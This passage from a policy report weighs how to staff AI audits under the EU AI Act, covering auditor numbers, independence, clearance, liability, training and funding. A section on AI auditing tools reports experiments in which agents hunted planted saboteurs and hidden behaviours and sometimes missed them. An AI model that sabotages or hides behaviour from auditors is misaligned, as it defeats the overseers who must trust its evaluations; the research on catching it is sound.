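| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
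| Telecommunications devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public AI auditors. The number depends heavily on the comparison used, as the range in the table shows. The nuclear estimate multiplies a team of 40 by 31 to 50. Stein and colleagues call the method simplistic, since an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. They also used a market size of $25 billion, which is far too low for 2026.

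They also assumed that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Covering the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice would then take up to 48 people for one model, more than the whole AI safety unit. Some auditors could work on two risks and many tests need fewer people, but the unit also has several developers to supervise.

### Independence, access, clearance and insurance

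A skilled evaluator may lack independence because they own shares in a developer, work for it under contract or hope for a job there. No one has counted the independent evaluators. The Commission filled its scientific panel, so independent experts exist, though perhaps not in fields such as phonetics or robotics.

Charnock and colleagues reported that no external evaluators had the deepest level of access to a closed model, which is still the best figure on access. Without that access, an expert in reading activations can gain experience with the most advanced models only by joining a developer and giving up independence.

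Access of this kind can also require a security clearance. Stein and colleagues suggest one for auditors who examine the internals of highly capable models, because their findings could help someone misuse the models. A clearance requirement would exclude some good candidates. The United Kingdom's standard clearance for secret material, for example, normally requires about five years' residence in the country, and another government may not recognise it.

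Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have insurance unless their member state takes on the liability. A large certification company can add AI to its existing policy more easily than a ten-person laboratory can buy a new one. There are no public figures on how many evaluators have a clearance or suitable insurance.

### How several requirements shrink the pool

Suppose 1,000 people can evaluate general-purpose models well, and a voice model needs an audit for biological risk. Assume that 15% of them understand speech, 10% understand biosecurity and 40% are independent of the developer. If these traits are unrelated, the number who have all three is

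1,000 × 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 6

If only half of the six could get a security clearance, three would remain. The percentages are invented, but similar ones would give a similar result, because each requirement shrinks the group that meets the others. The real number could be lower, since speech experts and biologists train in different departments and few people belong to both.

Dividing the expertise among a team makes the audit much easier to staff. The lead auditor can choose from 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.40 = 60 independent speech specialists for one place and 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40 independent biosecurity specialists for the other. However, every member must be independent. If the speech engineer owns shares in the developer, the biologist's independence does not remove that conflict of interest.

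Narrow certificates can therefore work with a small workforce if authorities let the members of an audit team hold the required certificates between them. If each auditor had to hold all of them, many audits would have no qualified auditor.

### Sharing the experts who exist

Shared pools would help most with skills that each organisation needs only occasionally. If 27 notifying authorities each needed a speech specialist for four weeks a year, they would need 108 weeks in total, or about two and a half full-time people. If each hired its own, they would need 27. National authorities can already call on the scientific panel's experts, and under recital 30 of the 2026 amendments, the fees should match what the Commission pays. Stein and colleagues also suggest a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with framework agreements to speed up their appointment.

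A shared pool of specialists works badly when all the authorities need it at once, as they might in the months before a deadline. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because if one specialist advises every authority and overlooks regional accents, every authority will overlook them.

Subcontracting similarly helps assessment bodies, because a university phonetician who would never become a full-time auditor may accept two weeks of work. But it can make capacity look larger than it is. Five bodies could each list the same university laboratory in their applications, and each application would look complete. A notifying authority should ask how many other bodies rely on the same subcontractor and how many weeks the subcontractor has promised to each.

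Secondments move people for longer, usually from one public employer to another. The Commission already borrows officials from member states. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, and the officials take what they learn back with them. Borrowing engineers from AI companies is riskier. Stein and colleagues suggest that a team for complex model evaluations could include senior representatives of the developer. They could explain how the model works and fix a broken test environment, but they shouldn't choose the tests or judge the results. University researchers and national laboratory staff would be safer choices for those two tasks, provided they have no financial tie to the developer.

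### Training academics

Training increases the total number of auditors, which sharing does not. The quickest way to do this is probably to teach evaluation to people who already have the scarce specialist knowledge. A phonetician could learn to design prompts, calculate sample sizes and check a scaffold in a few months, but a chatbot tester would need years to learn phonetics.

Short courses already teach some of the skills auditors need. ARENA, a training programme in London, teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety, including evaluations of language models, in about five weeks. Its participants can already program well, so a biologist who can't might need a longer course. Courses can't provide experience with unreleased models, but supervised work on real audits could, if developers allowed trainees to take part.

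Universities would need a reason to release their staff. Academic careers depend on publications, and an audit report may be confidential. An authority could pay for replacement teaching or let researchers publish their methods after a delay. Otherwise, the professors with the most useful skills may decline audit work, and newly trained students may take better-paid jobs at the companies they might have audited.

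### Protection from liability

One legal risk for auditors is that a developer could sue them or close their accounts because their tests broke the terms of use. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend the researchers' accounts. This would place little burden on careful developers. It would mainly help independent researchers, since an evaluator under contract already has permission for the agreed tests.

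The other risk is that people harmed by a fault the auditor missed will sue the auditor. Notified bodies have already faced such claims. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021, a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

Capping auditors' liability is a better compromise than full immunity, which would remove a good reason to be careful. Germany caps a financial auditor's liability for simple negligence at €16 million for an audit of a listed company, and at lower amounts for other companies. A similar cap would let insurers estimate their worst loss on an AI audit and could bring smaller laboratories into the market. However, victims of a serious failure might recover only part of their losses from the auditor, so the cap should not protect auditors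 who knowingly certify something they couldn't test.

### AI tools that do part of the audit

AI agents can greatly increase how much one expert can review. In Anthropic's experiment with planted saboteurs, reading all 2,100 test conversations at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours. Samuel Bowman needed two hours using the agent's scores and summaries. However, he also caught saboteurs that the agent's overall report had missed, so the time saved was useful only because an expert reviewed the agent's work.

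The same tools may be less reliable when less expert auditors use them. The auditors in Park and colleagues' study provoked more failures with AI help, but often accepted the agents' assessments with few changes. A firm that replaced its senior staff with beginners and good software might report more faults than before and still miss the serious ones.

Automation also seems weakest in some fields where specialists would be most useful. For generated video, the AI judges were so unreliable that people had to rate every output. Even on text models, where automation works best, AuditBench's agent missed the planted behaviour in about four in ten runs with its most effective tools, though stronger agents would probably do better.

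Using several tools helps only if they make different mistakes. If two tools each miss 40% of faults independently, 16% of faults will get past both. If they run on the same underlying model, they may miss nearly the same 40%. An auditor's independence is also in question when they examine a developer's model with an agent that runs on another model from the same company. Auditors should use models from more than one developer and regularly test their tools on planted faults.

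The tools are a good way to reduce routine work such as generating prompts and sorting transcripts, but they don't yet justify planning for fewer specialists.

### Whether talent is the real constraint

There may already be enough capable people, but too few customers, too little money or too little access for them to work as auditors. Demand for notified bodies is limited because most of the high-risk uses that Jacobs and colleagues mapped don't need an outside assessor, and harmonised standards could also reduce demand for biometric assessments. A body that hires three speech engineers today could wait years for enough work to pay them.

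Uncertainty about when the rules will apply makes that decision harder. BSI, which says it is already investing in AI expertise, warned that prolonged uncertainty would discourage investment and delay the supply of notified bodies, so it wanted fixed dates. The final law provides them, but it also postponed the requirements, and companies that remember the medical-device extensions may expect another delay.

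Limited funding makes it harder for governments to hire auditors. The New York Times report that Uuk summarises found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. Many of the missing auditors work for AI companies, which pay more, and a government could hire some of them if it raised its pay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. Building that capacity would take money as well as expertise.

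These arguments are persuasive for general evaluation skills, which a good engineer can learn fairly quickly. They are weaker for combinations such as speech and biosecurity, where higher pay would at first mostly move the same few people between employers. Low demand can also lead to a shortage of talent. If bodies wait for customers before hiring, they will all look for speech engineers in the same few months, and neither the training nor the designation will be finished in time.

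Governments could find out what most limits the supply of auditors before the deadlines. The Commission could invite bids for ten audits of speech models, offer competitive pay and guaranteed access, and plant a few flaws in the models. If plenty of teams applied and found the flaws, the earlier shortage was mainly due to a lack of money, demand and access. If few applied, or many applied but missed the flaws, training should come first.
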